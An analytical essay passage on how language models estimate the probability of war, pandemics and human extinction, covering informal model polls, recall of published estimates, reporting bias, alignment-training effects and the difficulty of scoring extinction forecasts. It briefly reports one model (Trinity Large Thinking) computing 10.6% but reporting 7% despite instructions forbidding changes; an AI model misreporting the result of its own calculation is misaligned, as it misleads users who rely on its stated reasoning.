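No study on the scale of Kauk's covers nuclear war, pandemics or extinction from all causes. The available evidence is informal. Opper, an AI vendor, publishes polls in which a few models, sometimes about 50, answer the same question, usually by choosing from a list. In some polls the models get each other's arguments and can change their votes. Each model normally gets one final vote, and the polls don't show how often it would vote the same way if asked again. Because single runs varied so much even in Kauk's study, these polls are best read as examples of answers models can give.

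Opper's *Can you estimate what is the probability of World War-scale or larger* asked 50 models for the probability of an armed conflict with at least 100 million casualties by the end of the century. The most common answer was 4–8%, with 22 votes. The closest human estimate is the XPT superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people by 2100. Almost any war that deadly would also count in the poll, as would many smaller ones, so a forecaster who accepts the 4% should give a higher probability for the poll's question. The models' most common answer is consistent with this, but it is a weak test.

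One of the explanations in that poll gives a reason not to read too much into the votes. Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, cited a statistical analysis of past wars that implies an 18% chance of a war that kills more than 130 million people by 2100. It called this the best anchor but voted for 4–8%, even though 16–32% was an option.

For pandemics, we have only a ranking from the models. In Opper's *Among nuclear war, epidemics, and natural disasters*, five of six models rated engineered epidemics as likelier than nuclear war or natural disasters to cause human extinction. The XPT superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a higher probability (0.074%) than engineered pathogens (0.01%). Toby Ord's *The Precipice* has the same order as the models, with about 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. Opper's poll didn't ask for probabilities, so it doesn't show how much likelier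 the models rated epidemics.

Opper's *Is it likely that nuclear war will happen* gives even less information about the models' probabilities. All six models answered no for the next five years. One of them, Grok 4.20, cited expert assessments that put the risk below 2% a year. The answer would be no whether the risk was just under 2% a year, which is almost 10% over five years, or 0.01% a year, which is 0.05% over five years.

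### How the options on offer change the answer

The options offered strongly affect the results of polls on extinction from all causes. Opper's *Total human annihilation in next 100 years* offered six models only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Four chose 25% and two chose 0%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that 25% was somewhat higher than most expert medians, while Sonar Pro chose 0% despite citing expert estimates of up to 10–19%. A respondent with an estimate of 10% has no good option on this list, so models with nearly the same estimate could round in different directions and appear to disagree by 25 percentage points.

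Opper's *Is humanity going to be extinct in 100 years?* asked almost the same question but allowed only yes or no, and all six models answered no. This is consistent with the 25% estimate, since a person who gives extinction a 25% chance should also answer no. But headlines based on the two results could seem to conflict, with one reporting that AI models give extinction a one-in-four chance and another that they unanimously predict humanity will survive. Opper's *What is the likelihood of AI exterminating humanity* has the same defect, since it asks for a likelihood over five years but accepts only yes or no. All six models again answered no.

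Two polls about AI are more puzzling. In Opper's *Chance AI ends humanity*, the options included 3%, 10% and 25%, and five of six models settled on 10%. In Opper's *What is your p(doom)*, which offered bands, three of five models chose 26–50% and the other two chose 1–10%. ("P(doom)" is a popular name for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) Four models took part in both:

| Model | Chance that AI ends humanity | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by superintelligent AI |
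|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 26–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10%, after first choosing 25% | 26–50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 1–10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10% | 1–10% |

The higher answers from Claude and Kimi make sense if they reflect the wider outcome, because disempowerment adds to the total. In the first poll, Claude stressed how hard it would be to kill every human, an obstacle that matters less for disempowerment. But Kauk's question also includes disempowerment, and 95% of his models answered below 16%. The *p(doom)* poll differed from his in several ways. It specified superintelligent AI, compared disempowered humans to pet cats, and offered a set of bands with 26–50% in the middle. Kimi had also changed its vote in the first poll after reading the other models' arguments. There are too many differences and too few votes to tell which one mattered.

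Coarse options can also produce answers that are hard to reconcile. Opper's *What is the probability of a large international conflict between world powers* asked about a world war in the next decade and had "<25%" as its lowest option. GPT-5.4 chose 25–50%. In the 50-model poll on wars with at least 100 million casualties by 2100, it chose 4–8%. Both answers can be right only if fewer than a third of world wars would reach 100 million casualties, even with no risk after the next decade. That is possible, but the model more likely picked a moderate-looking option from each list.

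Free-form answers avoid this problem but have others. Opper's *Consider the catastrophic risk probability from advanced artificial intelligence* asked about 50 models for a central estimate and an interval, and summarised the result as 10–20%. The question combined catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extreme suffering. GPT-5.1 gave separate estimates of 10–20% for a catastrophic outcome by 2100 and 7–12% for an existential one.

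In another Opper poll with the same title, the models were told to build their own mathematical model and not to use anyone else's estimate. The median rose to 21%, and the answers ran from about 1% to 64%. DeepSeek V3.2 gave the 64% answer, up from 10–20% in the simpler version. Grok 4 rose only from 10% to 12%.

Some of that range comes from bad arithmetic. GPT-5.5 pro gave the 1%, but its formula and inputs give about 24%. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% and then reported 7%, citing uncertainty, although the instructions explicitly forbade changing the output afterwards. Asking for a calculation may make an answer look better founded, but a reader has to check that the calculation produces the reported number.

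Kauk let the models write any decimal between 0 and 1, so his result does not depend on a list of options. It could still depend on the question's format, as the college graduates' answers did in the XPT organisers' follow-up survey. No systematic study has tested language models with examples of rare events or with odds of "1 in X", although one would cost little.

### Wording, role and language

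Kauk did not test the wording that named human inability to control AI as the cause, for which the researchers' median was 10% instead of 5%. If models also gave a higher probability for this narrower outcome, the inconsistency would be easier to establish than it was among the researchers, because the same model can answer both versions many times.

There is little direct evidence on how roles and phrasing affect the estimates. *LLM alignment experiment*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered a prompt eight times under each of four conditions. Its estimates changed with its assigned role, with keywords such as "reassure", and with repeated questioning in the same conversation. The post suggests that training rewards models for sounding helpful, so a request for reassurance produces a more reassuring number. That is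 plausible, but a small test of one old model can't show how large the effect is in current ones. Kauk gave his models no role and no earlier conversation, which makes his figures easier to compare with each other but less typical of everyday use.

Nobody has systematically tested whether the estimates change with the language of the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, Claude on 93.8%, Meta's Llama on 58.3% and the French company Mistral's model on 50%. Mistral's model refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions and voted yes on 82% of those it did answer, compared with 17% in German. Even if every refusal counted as a no, its share of yes votes in Romansh would be about 48%.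 A model's consistency across languages could differ between political votes and extinction estimates, but the differences between models are large enough that Kauk's English-language results can't be assumed to hold in other languages.

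## Do the models repeat what their training text says?

Models from different developers share training text that includes published estimates of extinction risk, arguments about AI and many alarming stories. Their agreement near 10% could therefore come from this shared text, with or without any real assessment of the danger. At least five explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

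| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: the model reproduces polls and famous estimates | Answers match well-known figures and change when new ones appear | The same answer from a model that never saw those figures |
| Salience: the danger seems likely because people write about it so much | Estimates rise with the amount of text about a danger, whatever its true rate | Accurate estimates for rare dangers with heavy coverage |
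| Alignment habits: training in helpful and safe behaviour shifts the probabilities | Answers differ before and after this training, and between developers | Similar answers before and after |
| Round numbers: the model favours figures such as 5%, 10% and 20% | Answers pile up on these figures | An equivalent answer on an unusual scale, such as 0 to 13 |
| Reasoning: the model weighs arguments and evidence | Answers respond to relevant evidence and ignore irrelevant details | Little response to new evidence or longer reasoning |

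### Recall of published estimates

Kauk searched the models' explanations for words such as "survey", "poll", "expert", "researcher" and "forecaster". About 580 of the 3,210 explanations, or 18%, contained at least one. The search could overcount or undercount the explanations that cite someone's estimate. It would include "AI researchers cannot yet control advanced systems", which cites no estimate, but miss an explanation that cited Toby Ord, Metaculus or "published forecasts", because none of those terms is on the list.

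A model can also use a published figure without mentioning it. The models explained their numbers only after giving them, with a limit of 150 words, and Kauk did not analyse the longer reasoning that some models produced first. An experiment on ordinary forecasting questions suggests that even this reasoning might not have revealed much.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions whose answers were already known. The outcomes of 201 questions were old enough that they could have appeared in every model's training data, while the other 276 were too recent to appear in any. They told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. If that had worked, the models would have done no better on the old questions than on the recent ones, but the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

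DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September 2024. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the better Brier score, 0.136 against 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions from after both training sets ended, so the old questions were not simply easier.

This almost never showed in the models' written reasoning. In models trained to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning texts did not mention anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier scale). The instruction worked best for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst for politics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy coverage makes knowledge of political events harder to suppress.

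That experiment was about outcomes rather than opinions, but it suggests that if a model explains its extinction estimate without mentioning a poll, that is weak evidence that it didn't use one. It also suggests that telling a model to ignore published estimates probably won't remove their influence.

Models seem better at setting aside something they have just read in the prompt. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) told models how a short everyday story had turned out, then asked them to set the outcome aside and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly overcorrected, giving the actual outcome a lower probability than they had before they were told.

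The 10% figure is only weak evidence that the models are recalling published estimates. Grace and colleagues published a median of 5% for the question Kauk asked, so the models aren't repeating the best-known answer to it. They might be repeating Ord's 10% or the researchers' 10% median for the wording about loss of control, or blending the researchers' 5% median with their mean of 16.2%. So many published figures lie between 1% and 25% that almost any answer in that range would match one of them.

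Newer models agree more closely with each other, as we would expect if they were recalling their training text, since they have had more published estimates to learn from and may share more training data. It is less clear why more expensive models give higher estimates. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested models on medical abbreviations and found that accuracy rose with how often a term appeared in the training text, but that larger models did well even on rare terms. So a more expensive model may know more of the literature on AI risk. That would raise its estimate only if the less famous estimates tend to be higher, which nobody has checked.

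### Dangers that people write about

People seldom state what everyone knows. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's colour less often if it has one typical colour than if it comes in several. This leads to reporting bias, a gap between how often something appears in text and how often it occurs. For example, *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that motorcycles may crash more often than planes, but plane crashes appear far more in the news.

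News coverage of causes of death differs greatly from the number of people each cause kills. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets' coverage differed little despite their different politics, so following more than one of them would not have corrected the imbalance.

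People's estimates err in the same direction. In a British study, *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, participants underestimated the share of avoidable deaths from cancer and cardiovascular disease and overestimated the share from injuries, infections, drugs and alcohol. According to *Operational Research* (2023), a broad review, most people overestimate rare, vivid dangers such as terrorist attacks and underestimate familiar ones such as car accidents. One likely reason is the availability heuristic, which *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes as judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

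News coverage may not explain all of it. Someone guessing at a share of 0.5% can be too high by many points but too low by at most half a point, so careless guesses at small shares tend to be too high even if nobody reads the news. Models could overestimate the probability of extinction for the same reason. If the true probability is far below 1%, a model with little evidence can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

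A language model learns almost entirely from what people chose to write, so reporting bias might affect it even more than it affects people. Early models did inherit the bias. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. This result is less reassuring for estimates of extinction, because a large model can learn the colour of a banana from the few texts that mention it, but no text contains the true probability of extinction.

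The obvious test would be to ask models how often people die of causes such as lightning, terrorism and kidney failure, and see whether the errors follow the amount of coverage each cause gets. The nearest existing work tests how well models know population statistics in general. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used ten large American datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, income and crime. For example, they asked models whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, then compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the output with the national survey. The models did poorly overall. However, the study measured the probabilities of the next word (or shares of repeated answers), not probabilities that the models stated, so a model that did badly might still give a good answer if someone asked it directly what percentage of 16-year-olds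 have used marijuana.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on 31 datasets in areas such as medicine and finance. The models were fairly good at ranking cases. In the median dataset, GPT-4o-mini gave a randomly chosen case with the outcome a higher probability than one without it about 72% of the time. The probabilities themselves were much less accurate. In many datasets, nearly all of a model's probabilities were too high, or nearly all were too low. If extinction estimates behave the same way, a model's ranking of dangers is more trustworthy than its percentages.

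Even when true rates are available, it can be hard to separate how common something is from how famous it is. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on diagnosing rare diseases and found that the less rare diseases were also the ones that textbooks made famous. Causes of death would be a better subject because their coverage differs widely from their frequency.

Reporting bias can affect opinions too. People who think it likely that AI will cause human extinction have more reason to write about it than people who find the idea absurd, so training text probably overrepresents the worried. A model that averaged the views in that text would give a figure that is too high even as a measure of what people believe.

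Five of the six models in Opper's poll ranked engineered epidemics above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, even though people have written about nuclear war for eighty years. This small result counts against salience as the main influence. It fits recall better, because Ord ranks the two risks in the same order, and it also fits reasoning better.

### Alignment training and round numbers

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and behave helpfully and safely. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested whether this changes its probabilities. They gave 16 models everyday situations, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers' measure, which they call skew, is:

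skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The skew is the sum of a model's answers for success and failure, minus 100. It was positive for fourteen of the models, reaching +16.6 points, and negative only for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). Most models therefore give too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama interpret positive values as optimism, but the formula doesn't justify that, because a model that answers 60% for success and 50% for failure gets the same +10 as one that answers 50% for success and 60% for failure.

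This matters for extinction because Kauk asked only about the bad outcome. A model that answers 10% might not answer 90% when asked for the probability that humanity avoids extinction. Asking both questions would take almost no extra effort.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after the later training. The skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models. So this training can change probability answers a great deal, and the direction depends on the developer. It explains differences between models better than it explains agreement among 33 developers, unless they all train their models to answer in a similar way on this subject. For example, they might all discourage both alarm and dismissal, which would favour a middling answer.

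The skew disappeared in every model when the situation explicitly included the probability. A model that recalls a published figure might therefore show little skew on Kauk's question too, while one that makes up a figure would show more. The proposed pair of questions could help distinguish recall from alignment habits.

A preference for round numbers can explain why a model writes 10% instead of 8.7%, but not why it writes 10% instead of 1% or 20%. Kauk's prompt allowed any number of decimals, and Kauk averaged five answers from each model, yet the median was 10.0%. That would be unsurprising if many models wrote 0.10 nearly every time. Kauk does not report how often they did, but anyone could count using the public raw answers.

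Models may also produce a number by converting a phrase, such as "unlikely but serious". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank such phrases much as people do but assign higher probabilities than people do to words like "unlikely". Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more uniform but did not correct this bias, and in some models the gap from human usage grew.

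Changing the answer scale would test the preference for round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 13, 10% becomes 1.3, which is not a round number. Jhang tried scales like this on problems with calculable answers. With smaller scales, the models copied percentages from the question much less often, but their answers were less accurate. If an extinction estimate changed on such a scale, some of the change might be due to this added error.

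### Do the models weigh evidence?

More expensive models give higher estimates, and longer reasoning raises the upper end of the interval. Kauk thinks these two results go beyond an average of human opinion. He suggests that capable models may have begun to understand what systems like them can do, and that their estimates may partly draw on this, but he says his results do not establish it. There is some evidence that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly and describe habits they acquired in training.

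The lack of a clear trend over time counts against this idea, unless progress in safety happened to cancel out progress in capability. The small effect of longer reasoning on the average estimate also counts against it.

Models respond to evidence, but unreliably. In *OptimismBench*, one favourable sentence, such as a statement that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. But when the researchers added evidence gradually, five models' estimates failed to move steadily in the right direction in 27% to 47% of cases.

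Researchers can also test whether irrelevant information changes an answer. The classic case is anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate towards it. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues asked models to act as managers and choose, for instance, what percentage of a budget to spend on promotion. In half of the trials, they first asked the models whether the manager would spend more than a random figure, such as 87%. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

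In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three older models that collection's tests of anchoring and three other judgement biases. The misleading prompts shifted the average answers by 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. Instructions meant to reduce the bias made the models' judgements slightly worse. A separate part of the benchmark, on salience, measured whether a model's choice between two texts depended on their order, so it is weak evidence about the availability heuristic and does not show that vivid dangers distort models' estimates.

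The newest models resist random anchors better, at least on factual questions. Jhang asked models for quantities with known values and showed each model a number either 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, so the two anchors differed by a factor of 2.25. Jhang told the models that the number came from either a random generator or a reliable source. On an index of the random number's effect, 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored about 0.95, so its high and low estimates differed by a factor of about 2.15. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, a difference of about 3%. GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had low scores.

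However, a bad hint is less likely to sway a model that can already answer the question correctly, and GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer so many of the questions that Jhang dropped both models from the formal anchoring tests. Nobody knows the probability of extinction, so a memorized figure such as Ord's 10% might still anchor a model's estimate of it. The results for factual questions can't rule this out.

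Another proposed remedy is to ask a model for several estimates and average them, since averaging repeated guesses from the same person can improve accuracy. Jhang asked for five estimates with weights. In one example, GPT-6.1 gave a 2% probability that a keen birdwatcher drives lorries for a living when asked once. Its five estimates ran from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The average hardly differed from the single estimate because the model wrote all five in one answer, each with the earlier ones already in its context.

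Averaging several estimates from a model did not reliably remove bias across five experiments. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's anchoring score fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. The largest confirmed effect was an increase in error. Jhang told models what had happened in a story and then asked how probable that event was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. When gpt-oss-120b gave five estimates instead of one, its error rose by 10.7 percentage points, although Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell by 4.2 points. There is no right answer to compare extinction estimates with, so nobody could tell whether the average had become better or worse.

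Recall combined with a bias toward round numbers seems the most likely explanation for the agreement near 10%. It accounts for the narrow range across developers, the closer agreement of newer models and the small effect of longer reasoning. Salience and alignment training may well raise or lower the answers, but the evidence on these comes from other questions. Reasoning probably contributes too, especially to the upper ends of the intervals. Kauk similarly finds it plausible that the answers reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment.

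### A good echo and a bad one

Even if the models repeat human opinion, their answers could be useful, depending on how they combine those opinions. Suppose 1,000 forecasters put a risk at 1% in a survey that hardly anyone reads, while one famous author puts it at 10% and 5,000 articles quote that figure. A good summary of opinion would count each person once and give about 1%. A model that had learned mainly from repetition would give a figure close to 10%, which would be a poor guide to what forecasters believe.

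It is hard to call the models' 10% a good summary, because human groups differ so much that it is unclear whose opinion it summarises. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets 10% each time would also not learn how widely researchers disagree. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on the risk that does not exist among people.

Researchers could test how well models summarise opinion by asking them to predict the median answer to each of the survey's three wordings, and then to a new, unpublished survey. A model that did well would be a cheap substitute for a poll. Its answer would still add little for a reader who had already seen the polls, and treating the two as separate evidence would count the same opinions twice.

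### Why 241 answers are not 241 judgements

Averaging many estimates helps when their errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If all the models were trained on the same exaggerated articles, their errors go in the same direction and averaging does not remove them.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that all n models are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If σ² is the variance of one model's error, the variance of the average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent models that would be just as informative:

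m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For Kauk's 241 models and an assumed correlation of 0.5:

m = 241 / (1 + 240 × 0.5) = 241 / 121 ≈ 2

On that assumption, the whole collection is equivalent to about two independent models. Adding more models would hardly help, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The result depends heavily on the correlation, so other values are worth trying.

| Assumed correlation between errors | Effective number of models |
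|---|---|
| 0 | 241 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows how strongly the models' errors are correlated in extinction estimates, because measuring an error requires knowing the truth. Kauk's reliability of 0.54 measures how repeatable one model's answers are, not whether different models make the same mistakes. The narrow range of the answers doesn't show the correlation either, because an error that all the models share shifts every answer equally and leaves the range unchanged.

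Other tasks suggest that the correlation between models' errors is well above zero. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, from different developers, tended to do well and badly on the same datasets. One model's performance accounted for about half of the variation in the other's, more than the difficulty of the tasks did. This result can't go into the formula because it correlates levels of performance rather than individual errors, but it is what one would expect from models trained on much the same text.

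### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Kauk suggests training a model without the published estimates to see whether its answer changes. The cleanest version would train two identical models, one on the full text and one on the same text with every numerical estimate of extinction risk removed but all the arguments kept. If recall explains the agreement, the second model's answers should move away from 10% or vary much more between runs. If they stayed the same, that would be evidence against recall. Removing all the figures would be difficult because people paraphrase them in many articles, podcasts and forum posts, and training a large model twice is expensive.

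Researchers would have more control if they invented a danger, such as a fictional volcano. They could add documents about it to a model's training text and separately vary the number of documents, the chance of an eruption that the fictional experts quote, and the strength of the geological evidence. If the model's estimate rose with the number of documents while the evidence stayed the same, that would support salience as the explanation. An estimate that followed the experts' figure would support recall, and one that followed the evidence would support reasoning. Asking the same question before and after alignment training would show how that training affects the estimate.

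Researchers already use part of this method. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted facts into training text at random, between 20 and 1,000 times each. The actual count missed the target by 24.3% for facts meant to appear 20 times and by 3.2% for those meant to appear 1,000 times. Some of the models were tiny by current standards, with only 360 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Models that small may be unable to give sensible probabilities, so the volcano experiment would need larger ones.

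New surveys offer an easier test. If models are recalling published estimates, and the next large survey of AI researchers reports a very different median, the estimates of models trained afterwards should move towards it, while those of older models should not. A safe choice of older model is one released before the survey came out, with web search switched off, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events from months after its stated cutoff. Old models can't be used to test the influence of the estimates published so far, since even the earliest model in Kauk's sample appeared three years after Ord's 10%.

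## Can a forecast of extinction be scored against what happens?

Knowing how a model arrived at a 10% probability of extinction would not tell us whether the forecast is good. A rain forecaster can wait to see whether it rains, then compute a Brier or logarithmic score. An extinction forecast can be scored only if humanity survives, so under the same formulas the lowest probability always scores best. Even if every forecaster reported their true belief, a single outcome would barely distinguish a good forecast from a bad one.

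### When only survivors keep score

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction by some date is p and reports a probability q. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the forecaster gets (1 − q)² if humanity dies out and q² if it survives. The expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Because the rule is proper, this is lowest when q equals p. But after extinction nobody is left to record a score, so the first term drops out:

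(1 − p)q²

The lowest value is now at q = 0, whatever p is, so the scoring rule is no longer proper. The logarithmic score fails in the same way, since (1 − p) × ln(1 − q) is highest at q = 0. A forecaster who puts the probability at 10% and one who puts it at 0.01% would both do best by reporting zero.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if some outcomes count for more than others in the scoring, the best report shifts towards those outcomes. For a yes-or-no question where a forecaster believes the probability of "yes" is p, and a "yes" has a chance c of reaching the scorers, the best report is cp/(cp + 1 − p). For extinction, c is zero. A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity could leave most people alive, but the forecasting site and its records might not survive. A forecaster who believes the probability of such a catastrophe is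 10%, and gives the records an even chance of surviving it, would do best by reporting about 5.3%.

The more familiar distortion favors constant pessimists, because after a disaster people ask who predicted it and forget the false alarms. Lerch and colleagues simulated a forecaster who knew everything knowable about a random quantity and another who always added 2.5 to the best guess. Over all cases, the exaggerator's mean squared error was ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12). Forecasters can also be punished for missing a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

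Some forecasters have noticed the incentive to report zero. *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a half-joking Metaculus comment that the best strategy on extinction by 2100 is to enter the lowest probability possible, because the forecaster earns points if humanity survives and nobody will care if it doesn't. The post warns that some users may take such comments quite seriously. Still, not everyone follows the advice. Metaculus users' combined forecast on jzima's (2017) question, *human extinction by 2100*, is 1%.

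Forecasters have little incentive to enter zero in any case, since someone who believes 1% would gain only about 0.01 on the logarithmic score, and not until 2100. The larger problem is that the score gives them no reason to work hard on an honest answer. Good Judgment Open told participants in its 2022 question *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* that it would not score their forecasts. This removed the incentive to enter zero but gave them no reason to forecast carefully. The XPT instead rewarded people for predicting each other's long-range forecasts.

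Language models probably have the same gap, although this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Developers can train a model to forecast by giving it questions with known answers and rewarding good scores. Any question about human extinction that has reached its deadline has the answer "no", whether the yearly risk was one in a hundred or one in a billion. A large enough set of questions about other rare events, such as dam failures, includes a few with the answer "yes", and these lower the score of a model whose forecasts have drifted to zero. No extinction question can ever provide that correction. If developers leave extinction questions out, training does not directly affect the model's answers to them, which then depend on what the model carries over from other subjects.

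### How little one survival shows

Now suppose two honest forecasters give extinction by 2100 probabilities of 0.38% and 10%. The first figure is the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, and the second is the median of Kauk's language models. The two groups answered different questions, but this example treats them as the same.

If humanity is still here after the deadline, the first forecaster had given that outcome 99.62% and the second 90%. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

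0.9962 / 0.90 ≈ 1.11

The outcome favours the lower forecast by 1.11 to 1. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally would now give the one with the lower forecast a 52.5% chance of being the better forecaster. The difference between their logarithmic scores, about 0.10, is the natural logarithm of 1.11, so it measures the same evidence.

Extinction would be much stronger evidence than survival, favouring the 10% forecaster over the 0.38% forecaster by 0.10/0.0038, or about 26 to 1, but nobody could use it. Favouring the 0.38% forecaster by 20 to 1 would take about 30 survivals, each over a separate period for which the two forecasters gave these same probabilities.

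High forecasts with near deadlines are easier to test. If one person gives extinction within three years a 90% chance and another gives it almost none, humanity's survival three years later favours the second forecast by about 10 to 1. Most published estimates are much lower or have much later deadlines, and some have no deadline. Kauk's question has none, so survival to any particular date will not count against the models' 10%.

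### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's record on other questions could not show whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G answer two different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but reports 1% for anything less likely than that, such as an event with a true chance of one in a million.

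F is the better forecaster by construction. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

A footnote sketches the reasoning. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, the forecasts differ on only a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, F's expected advantage is roughly proportional to ε for the logarithmic score and ε² for the Brier score, so its average advantage over all questions is on the order of ε² and ε³ respectively. Chance makes individual scores vary widely, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. The number of questions needed to detect a small difference grows as one over the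 square of that difference, which gives 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², for the Brier score.

These are orders of magnitude that leave out constant factors. The figures below are a recalculation, not taken from Narayanan and Kapoor. When the true probability p is below ε, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (ε − p)². Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is ε³/3, or 0.00000033 per question. For the logarithmic score, it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

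If F and G answer different questions, the variance of a single score is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. A 95% chance of the right ranking requires the expected difference to be 1.645 times its standard deviation, so the number of questions each must answer is:

N = 2 × variance × (1.645 / advantage)²

This comes to about 2 billion for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score, so the thought experiment slightly understates the difficulty under its own assumptions.

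But forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, which changes the result greatly. F and G now report the same number on 99% of the questions, so luck in the outcomes affects both scores equally and cancels out. Their scores differ only on questions with true probabilities below 1%. The formula therefore uses the variance of the difference between the two scores on the same question, which is only 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.0000000033 for the Brier score, and the factor of 2 drops out.

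| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Questions needed according to Narayanan and Kapoor | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Recalculated, different questions | About 2 billion | About 2 trillion |
| Recalculated, same questions | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |

Both scores now need roughly 100,000 questions, of which about 1,000 have true probabilities below 1%. The other 99,000 contribute nothing, so an organiser could leave them out and ask only about rare events. The true probabilities in those 1,000 questions average 0.5%, so about five events should happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. People could see that difference without a scoring rule, although chance could still obscure it.

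Two forecasters can be compared on just the questions they both consider unlikely without reintroducing the bias of selecting by outcome, which favours forecasters who exaggerate. As Lerch and colleagues explain, selecting by forecast is legitimate because a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities should match how often events happen, whether those probabilities are 1% or 60%.

So the impossibility that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes largely from giving the forecasters different questions. Their point still holds in practice, because real track records are short. The XPT has only 38 questions with known answers, and this test needs about a thousand rare events. A forecaster could have an excellent record in such a tournament and still overstate every small risk.

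### Three hundred events that don't happen

A larger exaggeration is easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine one forecaster who gives extinction by AI a 1% chance and another who gives it one in a million. Suppose the first forecaster has given 1% to each of 300 other events, all independent of each other, and none has happened. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this would be:

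0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

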